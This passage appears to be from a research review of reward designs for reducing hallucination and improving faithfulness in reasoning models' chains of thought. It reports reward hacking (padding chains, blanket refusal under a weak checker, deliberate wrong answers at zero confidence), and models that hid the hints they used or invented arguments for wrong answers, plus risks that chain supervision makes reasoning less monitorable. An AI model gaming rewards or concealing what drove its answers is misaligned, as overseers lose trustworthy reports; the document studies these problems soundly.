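- Deeper steps tended to contain wording that the model itself found improbable, although in general deeper steps are more predictable.

Excessive depth was often a sign of a failed check. In the cases that Sun and colleagues examined, the step before the spike in depth was often right, and the very deep step then introduced an error. They call this "spurious verification". Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that chains that lost a right answer often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure".

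The detector adds up the average depth and a measure of each of the three patterns, using adjustable weights. Sun and colleagues tested it with AUC, the probability that a detector gives a hallucinated chain a higher score than a truthful one, where 0.5 is chance. On chains from the 7-billion-parameter model, the detector scored 0.80 in mathematics, 0.65 in science and 0.74 on multi-hop questions. GPT-4o, which judged the chains by reading them, scored 0.75, 0.70 and 0.71.

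The same experiment includes SelfCheckGPT, the agreement-based detector that inspired SSC-GRPO's step score. It scored only 0.57, 0.51 and 0.52 on chains by the 14-billion-parameter model, though it beat the new detector in science on the smaller model's chains, with 0.68. The low scores suggest that agreement can be an unreliable sign of truth, but they don't apply directly to SSC-GRPO, because it gives more weight to rollouts with right answers.

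The patterns may not generalize well, because Sun and colleagues chose the weights separately for each model, subject and type of test. Average depth got a weight of 0 in several cases and 1.0 in another. To use the detector on a new subject, a developer would first need labeled chains from that subject. Lu and colleagues also warn that existing detectors are less reliable on complex reasoning than researchers had assumed. *RFS-Guard* (2026), a later detector based on internal activity, compares where the model's attention goes during a step with which other steps are closest to that step in meaning. Unlike agreement between rollouts, it needs no repeated sampling.

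### Turning depth into a reward

GRPO-R uses only the reasoning score, without the rest of the detector. Let $d_k$ be 0.1 times the score of step $k$, or 0 if the score is above 4, the threshold for overthinking. If the final reward is $R$ and the chain has $K$ steps, the step rewards are

$$\bar r_k = d_k - d_{k+1} \ \text{ for } k < K, \qquad \bar r_K = R + d_K$$

The reward for a single step looks odd, since it rises when the next step is shallower. But training credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that point on, and most of the terms cancel:

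$$\bar r_k + \bar r_{k+1} + \dots + \bar r_K = R + d_k$$

Each step's credit is therefore the final reward plus its own depth. In a chain with a right answer worth 1 and three steps that score 1, 3 and 2, the credits are 1.1, 1.3 and 1.2. If the second step scored 5, it would count as overthinking and get a credit of 1.0.

The paper's appendix gives a different rule, which caps high scores at the threshold instead of setting them to zero. With the same scaling, the overthinking step would then get 1.4, more than any step in the original chain. The two rules treat the failed checks in the previous experiment in opposite ways, and it isn't clear which one produced the results.

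Sun and colleagues chose this form because adding such differences to a reward is guaranteed not to change which behavior gets the highest total. But their algorithm then subtracts the average step reward from each step's reward before adding the rewards up. The credit then depends on how many steps remain, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

They trained two small models on 2,000 mathematics problems. Each cell gives the accuracy of the untrained model, then GRPO, then GRPO-R.

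| Test | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.2 / 77.0 / 78.8 | 46.6 / 48.0 / 49.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 36.7 | 10.0 / 3.3 / 13.3 |
| GPQA, diamond set | 35.4 / 35.9 / 41.4 | 20.2 / 24.7 / 24.7 |
| GPQA, main set | 33.3 / 33.5 / 37.1 | 19.7 / 21.4 / 24.3 |
| GPQA, extended set | 33.9 / 35.9 / 35.7 | 21.1 / 26.6 / 27.5 |

GRPO-R beat GRPO in eight of the ten comparisons, tied one and lost one. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because the three GPQA sets overlap and the Qwen model's scores on them are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The most promising result is the distilled model's 5.5-point gain on the diamond set, since the training did not include science.

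The abstract also reports "reduced hallucination rates", but the scores for the trained models measure only the accuracy of final answers. Nobody counted the false claims in their chains. The dataset behind the patterns is similarly limited. Its hallucinated chains all led to wrong answers, so it doesn't cover false claims in chains that reach correct ones.

Depth is also not directly connected to truth. A model might recall a birth year with little late internal revision whether it gives 1797 or 1792, and both dates would then earn the same depth reward. Raising the weight on depth above 0.1 gradually lowered accuracy, much as a larger $\lambda$ did in SSC-GRPO. Both signals seem to help only when given a small weight alongside an outcome reward.

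### Rewards for confidence and stability

A simpler internal signal is how sure the model is. Zou, Yao and Khalil (2025), in *Thinking, Faithful and Stable*, had a model state its confidence in its answer as a number $c$ between 0 and 1. The reward was $2c-1$ for a right answer and $1-2c$ for a wrong one. They also penalized spikes in the model's uncertainty about the next token (entropy) within its chain of reasoning.

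The confidence reward doesn't actually encourage honest confidence. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$(2p-1)(2c-1)$$

For any $p$ above 0.5, the expected reward is highest at $c = 1$. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an expected reward of 0.04 if it reports 60% and 0.20 if it reports 100%, so training encourages it to overstate its confidence.

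Zou and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 100 mathematics problems and tested it on 100 others. Accuracy rose from 34% to 37%. They call this statistically significant, but a difference of three problems in 100 could easily be chance. The average gap between stated confidence and correctness fell from 0.38 to 0.29. The share of responses in the required format rose from 52% to 96%, which may partly explain both changes.

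A model's confidence is some evidence that its claims are true. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), a study of models that exchange answers, found that the hallucination rate fell from 11.8% at the lowest confidence level to 6.4% at the highest. A confidence reward would miss the errors that remain at the highest level. A penalty for entropy spikes could make matters worse, because it would penalize a model for hesitating between 1792 and 1797 but not for writing 1792 without hesitation.

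## Scoring only the answer compared with scoring the whole chain

FSPO, FaithRL, SSC-GRPO and GRPO-R try to influence individual steps of a reasoning chain. A simpler option is to score only the answer, but improve how it is scored. For the question about Mary Shelley's birth, an outcome reward misses the false birth year in the chain, 1792, because the answer is a single word. If the user had asked for a short biography, the birth year would probably appear in the answer, and a checker that examined each claim there could catch the error. The case for response-level training is therefore strongest for long answers, which state many of the facts they depend on.

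### Meta's reward for long answers

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta and the University of Washington developed a reward of this kind in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025; ICML 2026). They first tested existing models on six sets of open-ended questions. On average, 44.7% of the claims in DeepSeek-R1's answers had support on the web, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. QwQ-32B scored 13 percentage points lower than its non-reasoning counterpart.

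These percentages come from VeriScore, a program that extracts the claims from an answer, searches the web for each one and has a language model judge whether the results support it. The obvious training reward is precision, the share of claims that are supported, but a model can raise its precision without becoming more knowledgeable. It can state one safe fact, which gets the same perfect score as fifty true ones and is much easier to produce, or it can change the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model wrote that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many true facts about immigration law.

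Chen and colleagues therefore combined three terms. If an answer has $T$ claims and $F$ of them are supported, its reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,B$$

The first term is precision, the second rewards detail, and $B$ is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the original model and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1. VeriScore scores only the answer, so the chain affects the reward only through the answer.

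The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained first to imitate its own best-supported responses and then with GRPO. The table gives averages over the six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
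| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's headline result is a hallucination rate 23.1 percentage points lower with 23% more detail. It comes from the fourth row, where $\lambda$ is 0, so the reward had no detail term. The number of unsupported claims per answer also fell by half, so the gain on this measure is real and not the result of padding.

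Rewarding precision alone didn't make answers less detailed in this experiment. The $+1$ in the denominator may have helped, since it gives a single true claim a score of only 0.5 and nine true claims 0.9. Answers did become less relevant, and adding the detail term made this worse. With the detail term but no relevance term, the model had the best precision in the table and the lowest win rate, because it filled its answers with true general statements that had little to do with the question.

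The relevance term is small, so it can change which answer scores higher only when the answers are close in precision. Suppose a relevant answer has 14 supported claims out of 20 and wins the comparison, while an irrelevant one has 40 out of 41 and loses. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the relevant answer earns 0.77 and the irrelevant one 0.95. The small term was apparently enough here, perhaps because a model's attempts at the same question tend to resemble each other.

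The evaluation used VeriScore's original claim extractor and verifier, while training used a faster version built on a different model. This makes reward hacking a less likely explanation for the gain, though both versions follow the same procedure. Chen and colleagues measured the length of the chains and classified their strategies, such as summarizing and comparing, but did not check whether the claims in them were true.

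### Tests that reward guessing

For short questions, the most useful change to the answer score is to stop treating "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the theoretical case for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that some false claims originate in a model's initial training on text, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests give no credit for that.

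Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. Such scoring favors guessing, just as an outcome reward does, and this is equally true for models that reason or search the web.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

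The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions of existing benchmarks. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. At $t = 0.5$ the penalty is 1, and at $t = 0.9$ it is 9. (For $t = 0.75$ the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, o4-mini would score −51 on SimpleQA and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

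This argument is about incentives. Evaluations influence which models developers choose to build, but OpenAI grants that they don't directly cause hallucinations. It is an open question how much changing the benchmarks would reduce the problem.

### TruthRL: three values for the answer

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea in training. A right answer earns 1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. In GRPO, the advantage of "I don't know" depends on the other rollouts in its group. It is +1.73 beside three wrong answers (rewards of 0, −1, −1 and −1) and −1.73 beside three right ones. Training therefore pushes the model toward declining the questions it usually gets wrong and answering those it usually gets right. With a two-valued reward that gives −1 to everything but a right answer, all four rollouts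 in the first group would score −1 and provide no signal.

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the average percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The last column is the remainder.

| Setting | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
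| No documents | Two-valued reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| No documents | Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| With documents | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| With documents | Two-valued reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| With documents | Three-valued reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The two-valued reward almost eliminated declining to answer, and when the model had no documents, it made wrong answers more common than before training. Because only the reward differs, this is the kind of matched comparison that the debate over reasoning models lacked, but it covers only answers.

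With documents, the model trained on the three-valued reward gave 7.8 percentage points fewer right answers than the two-valued version and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. If the difference consists of questions that only the two-valued model answered, that model was right on about 21% of them. Declining was then the better choice on most of them, assuming a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

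Scoring "I don't know" at −0.5 raised the hallucination rate on CRAG from 19.4% to 26.9%. Scoring it at +0.5 lowered the rate to 15.8%, but the model declined to answer a third of the questions instead of a quarter.

An answer score is only as good as the program that grades it. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a simple rule-based checker, the model learned to decline to answer nearly every question. Its hallucination rate fell to 3.6%, and its net score (right minus wrong) was −3.6, so it must have given almost no right answers.

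A model can also answer and say how sure it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, has the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

$$a - (q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$, its best report is $q = p$, which yields an expected reward of $p^2$. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 by reporting 60% and 0.20 by reporting 100%, so this formula avoids the incentive to overclaim in Zou and colleagues' confidence reward.

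The squared penalty matters because a logarithmic one, which also favors honest reports, can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. With $p = 0.1$, an honest attempt has an expected reward of about −0.23, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. In a test task, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. Its calibration was perfect, but its accuracy was 0, compared with 34.4% with the squared penalty.

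Neither a three-valued reward nor a confidence reward would discourage the chain that gives 1792 and answers yes. The model can be rightly confident in that answer, so it would earn no more reward by declining to answer or lowering its stated confidence.

### KnowRL: checking the facts in the chain

KnowRL targets that kind of chain. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, argue that outcome rewards leave the thinking process without factual supervision. Their fact reward therefore applies to the thinking text that precedes the answer. A model breaks that text into atomic facts, a verifier compares each one with reference knowledge for the question, and the reward is the share of facts with support:

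$$r_{\text{fact}} = \frac{\text{supported facts in the chain}}{\text{all facts extracted from the chain}}$$

The Shelley chain has one error among its three claims, so it would get 2/3, and the same chain with 1797 would get 1. This is an improvement on an outcome reward, which would score the two rollouts equally. But the share is a single number for the whole chain, so by itself it can't single out the false date as FSPO does. A model can also raise its share by padding the chain with easy true claims, and a true fact that is missing from the reference knowledge counts against the chain.

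In the version published in July 2026, Ren and colleagues report that KnowRL reduced the rate of incorrect answers on SimpleQA by 20.3% for models that had learned to reason by imitation. The models still performed well on GPQA and the 2025 AIME. The researchers say the method teaches models where their knowledge ends, so the models say "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer.

This headline figure is limited evidence that checking chains helps, because the rate of incorrect answers also falls when a model declines more questions. TruthRL greatly reduced wrong answers with a reward that ignores the chain. Ren and colleagues show the factual accuracy of the chains themselves only in training curves.

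### The same training with three kinds of supervision

The most direct comparison comes from Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, a different team from the one behind MARGO, trained models with a variant of GRPO under three conditions:

- **Full supervision:** a judge model extracts every claim in the chain and checks it.
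- **Summarized chain:** the model writes its chain, condenses the reasoning into a short summary and submits the summary for checking.
- **No supervision of the chain:** the judge checks only the final answer.

The training set mixed short-answer questions with two kinds that called for long responses. For the first kind, the model received a web document of 32,000 to 80,000 characters and a question about it. For the second, it received an open-ended question, and only the judge could see the document. The reward for a long response was 1 if the judge found support for every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for garbled text and up to 0.2 for giving too little information.

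Wang and colleagues plotted all three conditions over 100 training steps. Full supervision improved results on FACTS Grounding, which tests answers based on a supplied document, but worsened them on LongFact, which tests answers from memory. They concluded that supervising the chain did not significantly improve long answers and required a great deal of computation, so they dropped full supervision from the main experiments.

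The main experiments compare the other two conditions. Each cell gives the percentage of responses with no unsupported claim before training, after training with only the answer scored, and after training with a summarized chain, in that order.

| Test | MiMo-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 35.0 / 82.3 / 79.4 | 47.1 / 82.4 / 79.4 |
| FactScore | 1.0 / 21.2 / 10.0 | 5.0 / 44.0 / 44.2 |
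| LongFact | 32.0 / 43.0 / 51.5 | 38.0 / 74.7 / 73.0 |

Scoring only the answer did better in four of the six comparisons. FactScore and LongFact each used 100 questions, so a gap of one or two points is not meaningful, but the results show no sign of a general benefit from the summary. The paper describes the gains without supervision on FACTS Grounding and FactScore as marginal, but the table shows gains of between 20 and 47 points.

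Some of the improvement came from the models saying less. Training that scored only the answer cut Qwen3-4B's FactScore answers from an average of 16.6 claims to 5.2. The trained Qwen models also refused about 30% of the FactScore questions, and a refusal counts as correct because it contains no claims. If that 30% applies to the answer-only version, refusals account for roughly 30 of its 44 points, and only about one in five of the answers it did give had no unsupported claims.

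On the short questions in TriviaQA, scoring only the answer cut Qwen3-4B's wrong answers from 65.9% to 18.8% and raised its right answers from 33.7% to 41.2%. With a summarized chain, wrong answers fell less, to 28.9%, but right answers rose more, to 45.4%.

Refusal also depended on the wording of the prompt. In a separate experiment, half the training prompts contained an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When Wang and colleagues removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model stopped refusing, and its accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

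### Why full supervision may have looked bad

Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge mistook tentative or later corrected steps for final claims. Their explanation applies the workspace argument, and it is a criticism of how they scored the chain more than of the decision to score it. The result might have been different if the judge had removed retracted claims before scoring.

The all-or-nothing reward may be a larger problem. If full supervision used the same rule that was applied to answers, one unsupported claim anywhere in a long chain would reduce the main reward to 0. With 5% of claims unsupported, as in the earlier calculation, only 7.7% of 50-claim chains would pass, compared with 77% of five-claim answers. Eight chains of that length would all fail about half the time, leaving the model little to learn from. The comparison would then favor short texts over long ones, regardless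 of whether checking chains is useful. Wang and colleagues tested the share of supported claims as an alternative reward and found a slight advantage in claim-level accuracy, but they don't report trying it with full supervision.

When a question came without a document, the judge checked claims against pages collected to answer that question. A chain covers more than an answer does, so more of its true claims will be missing from those pages and count as unsupported. This would explain why full supervision did worse on LongFact than on FACTS Grounding, where the model and the judge have the same document.

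FaithRL and GRACE, which gave credit for individual sentences or steps, improved both answers and reasoning chains. Their models worked from a supplied text, as in FACTS Grounding, so the results are compatible. Chain-level scoring seems to improve answers when suitable evidence is available and the reward gives partial credit. It has not yet shown the same benefit for open-ended questions answered from memory.

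### Answers can't show whether chains became truer

Wang and colleagues measured only responses. Their experiment is fair evidence that their version of chain supervision wasn't a good way to improve answers, but it can't show whether full supervision made the chains truer. Training might have removed half the false claims from the chains without changing the answers, because a claim like 1792 often makes no difference to the answer. The reverse is also possible, since GRPO has sometimes improved answers while making chains less faithful to their source.

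TruthRL's appendix comes closest to testing both approaches. A judge model scored the reasoning as well as the answer, and Wei and colleagues tried three ways of including the reasoning score in the reward.

| Training | Right minus wrong answers | Wrong answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 43.5% | 50.2 |
| Answer reward only | 37.2 | 19.4% | 56.6 |
| Reasoning reward multiplies the answer reward | 37.0 | 19.4% | 54.7 |
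| Reasoning reward added to the answer reward | 36.1 | 19.1% | 59.1 |
| Reasoning reward only for right answers | 35.6 | 19.3% | 55.1 |

Most of the increase in the overall reasoning score can be explained by a change in the mix of answers. Before training, the reasoning score was 92% for right answers, 12.1% for wrong ones and 0% for admissions of uncertainty. If those three figures had stayed the same, the new mix alone would have raised the overall score from 50.2 to 54.4. Wei and colleagues take the second row as evidence that an answer reward implicitly improves reasoning, but only the remaining two points or so could reflect better reasoning.

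The judge was also asked whether the reasoning gave precise and relevant information for answering the question, not whether each claim was true. The chain with 1792 addresses the question directly and leads to the right answer, so it might well pass. A proper test would use a verifier that played no part in training to count the false claims in both the chains and the answers.

Until someone runs that test, the choice depends on how the chain is used. If a developer discards the chain and users see a long answer that states its facts explicitly, scoring only the answer covers most of what can mislead them. If people read the chain, or an agent stores it for later tasks, scoring only the answer doesn't check the chain they rely on.

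### Costs and loopholes

TruthRL needs one judgment per rollout, on whether a short answer matches the reference. Checking a long answer takes much more computation. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds, but their verifier occupied 32 high-end GPUs, as many as they used to update the model. Their trained model's answers contained about 40 claims each, so a chain with 200 claims would need five times as many searches and verdicts per rollout. FSPO and FaithRL avoid most of this computation by using a small verifier and a passage supplied with each question.

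Both kinds of reward can be hacked, but the hacking is easier to notice when only the answer is scored. A model that games an answer score becomes terse, goes off topic or declines too often, and users or testers will see this in its responses. Developers can then add a reward term to correct the problem, as Chen and colleagues did for relevance, but such fixes have limits. When Wang and colleagues tried to stop answers from shrinking by rewarding them for making more claims, the answers grew longer and less accurate.

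Gaming a chain score can be harder to spot because fewer people read the chain. FaithRL's models repeated supported sentences until Nie and colleagues penalized the repetition. If the judge reads only a summary of the chain, the model can write 1792 in the chain and avoid a penalty by leaving the year out of the summary.

Full supervision closes that gap but gives the model a reason to write down fewer of its doubtful steps. Wang and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues, who found that supervising chains directly can modestly improve performance but may also encourage models to hack the reward. For example, a model could learn to answer yes without mentioning a birth year, so that its chain would contain no false date even if a false date still determined the answer.

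## Whether the answer rests on the written reasoning

A chain of reasoning can contain no false claims and still not support its answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that could search Wikipedia several times before answering. On a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics, it used up its searches, wrote that it needed to find out who got the prize, and answered Wilhelm Röntgen. The answer is right and that last thought contains no false claim, but the thought gives no reason to choose Röntgen.

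Anyone can spot this mismatch by comparing the chain with the answer. A match establishes visible consistency but not process faithfulness, because a model can write a sound argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

### Thoughts, searches and answers

Xu and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, studied search agents, which alternate between thinking, searching and reading the results. They define three kinds of faithfulness, each of which compares one piece of text with another:

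- **Think–search:** the query follows from a gap in knowledge that the preceding thought raised.
- **Information–think:** the thought after a search makes valid use of what the search returned.
- **Think–answer:** the last thought supports the answer.

Information–think faithfulness is source faithfulness applied to each search. Think–answer faithfulness is close to what the consistency field in UIPCA records.

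Xu and colleagues first tested six search agents that other teams had trained without any reward for faithfulness. On HotpotQA, a Claude model judged that one agent, Search-R1, used the retrieved documents properly in 56.4% of cases. The best of the six did so in 58.6%.

Their training method, VERITAS, adds two small terms to the outcome reward:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{info-think}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{think-answer}}$$

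A 14-billion-parameter verifier, trained on another Claude model's labels, produces the information–think score. It agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 examples. The think–answer score depends on whether the answer's wording appears in the last thought. The reward has no think–search term because the agents' searches usually matched their thoughts already.

With these weights, a wrong answer gets a reward of at most 0.07 and a right one gets at least 1. VERITAS therefore never gives a wrong answer a higher total reward than a right one, which FSPO can do. Accuracy fell when the weights rose above 0.05.

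The table gives average percentages over seven question-answering datasets. All five models started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Reward | Right answers | Information–think | Think–answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Answer and format | 43.6 | 36.3 | 15.0 |
| Answer and information–think | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| Answer and think–answer | 43.9 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
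| Answer and both faithfulness terms | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |

The model in the format row, which produced the Röntgen example, earned an extra reward for formatting its responses correctly. It got about as many answers right as the answer-only model, but only 15.0% of its answers appeared in its last thought, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

The gains from VERITAS are more modest. The paper reports relative improvements of about 14% in information–think faithfulness and 7.7% in think–answer faithfulness, which are 8.5 and 6.2 percentage points. The same verifier supplied the training reward and the information–think scores after training, so some of that gain could be reward hacking. A model can also easily pass the think–answer test by ending its thinking with the answer, without giving a reason for it. The increase in right answers doesn't have these problems, but it is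 at most 1.6 points.

Xu and colleagues saw what they considered reward hacking when they applied the information–think reward from the start of training. Faithfulness reached 76.6%, higher than in any row of the table, while accuracy was 43.3%. They therefore used only the outcome reward for the first pass through the data and phased in the other terms afterwards. But the early version may simply have been more faithful rather than hacking the reward, since its accuracy was no worse than the answer-only model's. Measuring faithfulness with a judge that wasn't used in training could have settled this.

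### A detector that compares several chains

When a model answers the same question several times, comparing its reasoning chains can also expose a lucky or shaky answer, even if the final answers mostly agree. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of a model's four answers were New York, but one chain had Smith founding Smith Barney, another settled on "Smith & Nance", and a third connected him with Ogilvy.

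Their detector, RACE, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, takes a main response and five extra samples. A small model condenses each chain to the steps that lead to its answer. RACE then adds up four scores:

1. how strongly the other chains contradict the steps of the main one
2. how much the sampled answers vary
3. how poorly the main chain predicts the sampled answers
4. what share of the names in the full main chain disappear when the small model condenses it

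A higher total means the main answer is more likely to be false. On HotpotQA, RACE's AUC for QwQ-32B was 0.81, compared with 0.78 for the best method that used only answers. RACE beat every answer-only method in 27 of 28 combinations of reasoning model and dataset. Of the four scores, the contradiction score was the most useful by itself, while the score for disappearing names was barely better than chance.

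These results show that chains contain evidence about whether an answer is wrong, but not that RACE can find false claims in chains, because the labels covered only the answers. If RACE flagged the chain that gives Mary Shelley's birth year as 1792 but correctly answers yes, the test would count that as a false alarm.

RACE doesn't measure process faithfulness either. It uses the small condensing model, rather than the model that wrote the answers, to score how well a chain predicts them. The score shows whether the text would lead another model to the same answer, not whether the original model relied on it.

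### Hints that models use without mentioning them

An experiment that Anthropic announced in April 2025 tested process faithfulness by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. The hints, some right and some wrong, included a statement that a Stanford professor favored an option, an answer hidden in fake metadata, and a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

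Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

A fact-checker can't catch this kind of omission if the hint is right. Suppose a prompt asks whether Mary Shelley was born before 1800 and mentions that a professor thinks she was. The model could answer yes because of the professor but write only that she was born in 1797, which is before 1800. Every sentence is true and supports the answer, so FSPO and FaithRL would both reward the reasoning.

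Anthropic researchers suspected that harder tasks would force a model to rely more on its written reasoning and therefore to mention more of what influenced it. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an outcome reward on difficult mathematics and programming problems. The rate at which the model mentioned these influences rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off without exceeding 28% and 20% respectively. The relative gains were large because the rates started low, and both must have begun below 20%.

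*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (February 2026) also examined outcome training and found that whether it makes reasoning chains more informative varies with the difficulty of the training and test questions.

In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Their reasoning often contained an invented argument for the wrong option, such as that fish increases the risk of cancer. Checking facts would help here, because an argument for a false conclusion usually includes a false claim.

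### What an unmentioned hint shows

Anthropic acknowledges that the hint test's setup was contrived and that the questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed a chain of thought at all. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that any explanation in words has to compress a computation spread across a large network. An explanation that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without misrepresenting the computation.

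This objection is stronger for some chains than for others. If a model knew that Shelley was born in 1797 and the professor's opinion only made it more confident, a chain that cites only the date is incomplete. If the model would have answered no without the professor, the chain leaves out the deciding factor, and a reader will misunderstand why the model answered yes.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR asks whether chains of thought contain enough information for developers to monitor models, even if the chains leave things out. Its experiments suggest that they might. METR recommends thinking of a chain more as a tool for tasks that need memory or planning than as a story about the model's reasoning.

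Later repetitions of the hint test support this distinction between tasks. Arav Dhoot tested 11 models from six families and found that they often used simple hints without mentioning them, but rarely did so when the hints required computation. A model tends to write down its steps when it has to work something out. Questions like the one about Shelley's birth are therefore poorly suited to process faithfulness, because a model can recall a year and compare it with 1800 without writing either step.

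In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with Anthropic's six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each type of hint. Mention rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than parameter count did.

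These rates are mostly higher than Anthropic's, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. That difference is too small to explain the 50-point spread between models, so low rates in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 don't show that all reasoning models are equally unfaithful. The study leaves out the leading closed models of 2026.

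Other experiments test which parts of a chain affect the outcome. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) stopped four models at different points in their chains, sampled many final responses from each point and measured how often the models refused a request. Most segments of the chain made little difference to the refusal rate. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) had five models give trial answers as they reasoned. Between 41% and 52% of the tokens came after the first trial answer that matched the final one.

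That second result probably overstates how much text is redundant. On a yes-or-no question, a guess at the first step would match the final answer about half the time. Later text may also be a real check that confirmed the answer. Still, if even a third of a typical chain comes after the model has settled on its answer, a reward that weights all sentences equally will be based in large part on claims that the answer doesn't depend on.

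### Does rewarding facts make chains less revealing?

An objection to all training that targets a model's written reasoning is that the model may learn to write whatever scores well, whether or not it reflects the model's computation. The written reasoning would then become a poorer record of how the model works.

One reply is that checking facts is different from penalizing stated intentions. Rejecting "1792" doesn't directly train the model to hide that it relied on a hint. How well this reply works depends on the method. An encyclopedia would neither support nor contradict "I'll go with the professor's answer", so FSPO should treat it as neutral. FaithRL has no neutral verdict, so the same sentence could get −1 for lack of support, which would train the model to leave it out.

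The reply also fails when a false claim accurately records the model's reasoning, as 1792 does if the model has stored that year and relies on it. Training can make the chain truer by correcting the stored year, which keeps the chain faithful, or by changing only what the model writes, which makes it less faithful. A verifier that reads the text can't tell which happened.

No published experiment seems to test the reply directly. One could train two copies of the same model, one with a factual reward and one without, then give both the hint test. If the copy with the factual reward mentioned hints as often as the other and made as many checkable claims, that would be good evidence for the reply.

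The closest results come from training with other rewards. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded chains for being informative about the model's own output, without labels or a monitor. This made three models with deliberately degraded chains easier to monitor, and in other models it made the chain more relevant to the answer. Rewarding a chain therefore doesn't always make it less useful. But a chain can be informative about an answer just by stating it early, and the reward doesn't depend on whether its claims are true.

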